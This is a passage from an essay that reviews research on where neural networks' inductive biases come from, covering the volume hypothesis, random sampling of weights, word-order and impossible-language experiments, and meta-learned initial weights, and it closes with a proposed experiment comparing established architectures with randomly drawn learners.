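Peleg and Hein found that wider networks helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check, and that deeper networks hurt both. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied a simpler problem in which they could prove what happens. The learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements. In the simplest case, it represents the table as a product of weight matrices,

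W = W_d × … × W₂ × W₁,

where the depth d is the number of matrices and the width k is the size of the inner ones. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries and the learner got 15 measurements, so many different tables fitted the data.

Greater width makes guess-and-check worse. As k grows, the entries of a randomly drawn table behave increasingly like independent random numbers, so the measurements don't help predict the rest of the table. Guess-and-check then does no better than a single draw that ignores the data. An earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent still generalises well in one such case, so it is provably better than guess-and-check there.

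Greater depth helps guess-and-check generalise when every row of the true table is a multiple of the same row. The product of many random matrices is close to a table of this form, so the architecture's bias suits the problem. In this case, the chance that guess-and-check fits the data but generalises badly shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the depth. The proof assumes such a table and networks without activation functions, so it doesn't contradict Peleg and Hein's result for images.

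Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extend the theory to ReLU networks with ordinary continuous weights. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data. If someone draws a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n training examples, its error rate on new examples is, with high probability, at most about

w × d × W × D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound holds because a large network can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, which outweigh the settings that fit the data but generalise badly. Doubling the width doubles the bound, although it roughly quadruples the number of weights. A similar bound holds even if some training labels are wrong. The theorem is reassuring only if the small network really is small relative to the amount of data, and nobody has shown this for human language.

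Experiments on the volume hypothesis had produced conflicting results. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, found support for it in a small network trained on spirals. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used much larger training sets than Peleg and Hein did, also supported it in many cases. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that differences in the amount of data explained the conflict.

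They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and replaced guessing with a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often. This lets it estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, including extremely rare ones. The results for their basic network, with about 76,000 weights, were as follows:

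| Training images | Digits: random weights | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random weights | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The accuracy gap between gradient descent and random weights shrank in most of their comparisons as the training set grew, which supports their explanation. But a gap in percentage points tends to shrink anyway as both accuracies rise. Measured by the ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage grew on the digits and shrank on the clothing. On the digits, random weights made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

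### The chance of drawing a language model

Random guessing has almost no chance of finding a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated that random starting weights would have about a 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small model with about 31 million weights. They started from the trained weights, moved in random directions until the predictions changed too much, and used the distances to estimate the size of the region where the model behaves nearly the same.

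This number depends heavily on the chosen distribution. At 16 bits per weight, Pythia 31M takes up about 500 million bits. Tossing a coin for every bit would have a chance of about 1 in 10 to the power of 150 million of producing exactly this model, which is still negligible but vastly more likely. The method also tends to underestimate the region's size, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much. Above all, the estimate covers only networks that behave like this particular model. Other regions may contain equally good language models, and nobody knows how many.

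Comparisons between regions are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose deliberately trained an image classifier to generalise badly. It occupied a smaller region than a normal classifier did, as the volume hypothesis predicts.

Random draws work much better near weights that training has already found. *Neural Thickets* (2026) adds random changes to the weights of pretrained models, keeps the versions that do best on a task and combines their answers by vote. Changes that improve performance are common around large models and rare around small ones. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the gains on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the model's output scores, without changing any weights. The gains may therefore come from varied answers, selection and voting rather than from specialised models close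 to the pretrained weights.

All these experiments sample weights within an architecture that somebody had already chosen. They can show how much the architecture's success depends on gradient descent, but not how unusual it is among the architectures people could have built.

### Searching beyond familiar designs

Researchers have explored unfamiliar architectures much less. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for new activation functions. They described each function by about 50 points joined by straight lines, and used a program to adjust the points to improve accuracy on new data.

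In image classification, a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use, and accuracy hardly improved. The new functions were clearly better than ReLU at predicting numbers, and they also helped on tabular data and algorithmic problems. Selection would produce this pattern, since it would make popular components close to the best on the tasks that guided the field but worse on others.

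However, a search for activation functions that began from a flat line found wave-shaped ones that worked as well as ReLU on images. Researchers may therefore have settled on one of several good solutions. The study used no language tasks, and a search for the best functions can't show how common good ones are.

### Word order in artificial languages

For language, the closest thing to a controlled comparison of architectures uses invented languages. In *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) wrote a small grammar with made-up words and six switches. One switch puts the verb before or after its object, and another puts adjectives before or after nouns. The switches give 2⁶ = 64 languages, and every sentence exists in all of them with the same words in a different order. The comparison therefore avoids the differences in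 subject matter and vocabulary that would affect one using English and Japanese.

White and Cotterell trained transformers and LSTMs on each language and measured perplexity (e raised to the average loss), which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity on all 64 languages, whereas the transformers had much lower perplexity on some word orders than on others.

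Neither pattern resembles human languages. The transformers did about as well with object–verb–subject order, which is very rare, as with subject–object–verb order, the most common. Human languages also tend to order words consistently. For example, languages that put verbs after objects usually put words like "with" after nouns. The transformers did not generally do better with consistent languages.

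The move from LSTMs to transformers therefore gave language models a new word-order bias, probably without anyone intending it. This bias differs from the one a theory of universal grammar would need, which counts against the idea that selection has made transformers human-like in this respect. But the experiment compares only two designs, both already successful, and each model learned from just 8,000 simple sentences.

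### Initial weights can matter more than architecture

A learner also includes its initial weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used meta-learning, which trains a network's starting point on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. If θ stands for the initial weights and α for the learning rates, one step of training on a new task gives

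θ′ = θ − α × (gradient of the training loss at θ).

Meta-learning adjusts θ and α until the average loss on new examples is as low as possible after this single step. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained 430 networks of four types. In one test, a network had to sort handwritten characters into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each:

| Architecture | Random initial weights, 200 steps | Meta-learned initial weights, 1 step |
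|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MLP) | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

The convolutional network, designed for images, led the transformer by 62 points with random initial weights and by 5 with meta-learned ones. On the simpler task of learning rules such as "red and not striped", differences between architectures almost disappeared. In an earlier experiment that Bencomo and colleagues cite, a network with meta-learned weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples instead of about 20,000.

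Architecture mattered again when the new tasks differed from those used in meta-learning. When meta-learning used only ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy fell to 55.4%, while the convolutional network's fell only to 89.8%. In a test of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), all networks trained on divisors up to 20 failed badly on divisors from 21 to 40.

To sample learners at random, researchers therefore have to specify the initial weights as well as the architecture. Using the meta-learned weights would bias the sample, because the procedure optimised them for tasks like those in the test.

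### Impossible languages

Experiments with impossible languages test whether successful models share human limits on learning. In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions reversed or shuffled the words, and others moved a marker on the verb four words later. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most efficiently, which suggested it had a bias towards human-like languages.

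Bowers and Mitchell reply that GPT-2 learned several of the altered languages almost as easily as English. The hardest one shuffled the words at random, so it had no word order to learn. Kallini and Potts also cite a 2025 reply by Hunter, who objects that the original study did not compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases.

Tests on more languages weakened the original finding. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares real languages with altered versions in 54 cases, and GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28, just over half. The results varied widely by type of alteration. GPT-2 did better on the real version for eight of nine languages when the alteration shuffled nearby words, but for only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence.

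*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports the opposite for reversal. A small GPT-2 reached a loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. The experiment had only one run per condition, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, tested whether the differences persist in larger models. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on ordinary English:

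| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even positions first, then odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Same shuffle every time | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Verb marker four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| New random shuffle each time | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

In terms of information theory, the last row is different because a random shuffle adds information that no learner can predict, since ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders. The other alterations are reversible, so the new text contains as much information as the original, and an ideal learner that knew the rule would predict both equally well.

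Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, which lets them master impossible languages. The evidence for an effect of size alone is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the safest comparison is within Qwen, where the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed near 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion weights and fell only at 14 billion. Jia and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger models from pretrained weights, so these models had already learned English and only had to learn how the altered text differed from it, whereas a child starts without a first language.

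The experiments give little support to the idea that selection has given transformers a consistent bias towards human languages. But GPT-2, Llama and Qwen are all products of that selection, so the results don't show whether a randomly chosen learner would behave differently.

### A design for the missing test

A direct test would compare survivors with randomly drawn learners that had the same opportunities. Its main steps could be as follows:

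1. **State the family.** List the options for each part of a learner, such as attention, recurrence or convolution for combining words, along with depth, activation function, normalisation, initial weights and optimiser. Publish the probability of each option before training anything.
2. **Use more than one distribution.** One could give equal chances to published options, and another could include arbitrary activation curves like those in Teney and colleagues' search. A conclusion that holds under only one of them is a conclusion about that distribution.
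3. **Draw the learners.** Draw about 300 from each distribution and keep those that train badly in the results, because dropping them would be another form of selection.
4. **Add the survivors.** Include a standard transformer, an LSTM and a state-space model such as Mamba, all of similar size. Start every network from newly drawn weights, never pretrained ones.
5. **Equalise data and tuning.** Give every learner the same 10 million words and the same number of attempts, perhaps 20, to find good training settings. The survivors should not get their published settings, which are the product of years of tuning. Choose the settings by loss on separate text, not by the final tests.
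6. **Test on old and new tasks.** The old tasks would include predicting English and judging grammar. For the new ones, a program would generate artificial languages and other sequences after the list of learners was final, so nobody could have selected a design for them.

With 20 attempts each, 300 learners need 6,000 training runs. That is a lot, but the networks could be small, and Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 very small ones. The main result for each task would be

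share = (random learners that do at least as well as the survivor) / (all random learners).

If none of the 300 learners does as well, the true share of learners that would is below 1%, with about 95% confidence. Each learner should have several runs on every task.

If the selected learners beat nearly all random learners on the old tasks but only about half on the new ones, they are probably adapted to what the field has measured. If they lead on every task, they may have a broadly useful bias or simply be easier to train. If many random learners did as well as the selected ones even on English grammar, selection would have contributed little at this scale. The results might differ for larger models, so the researchers should repeat part of the test at a second size.

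The comparison would show whether survivors are unusual, but not whether selection made them so. To find out, researchers could run selection themselves. They would divide the random learners into two groups, keep the best tenth of one group by benchmark score and a random tenth of the other, and make small changes to the remaining designs. After ten such rounds, the first group could have gained up to about 33 bits of information from selection, and the second group none. The researchers would then test both groups on the new tasks. Since the groups would differ only in how the researchers chose which designs to keep, any consistent difference in how they learned would be an effect of selection.
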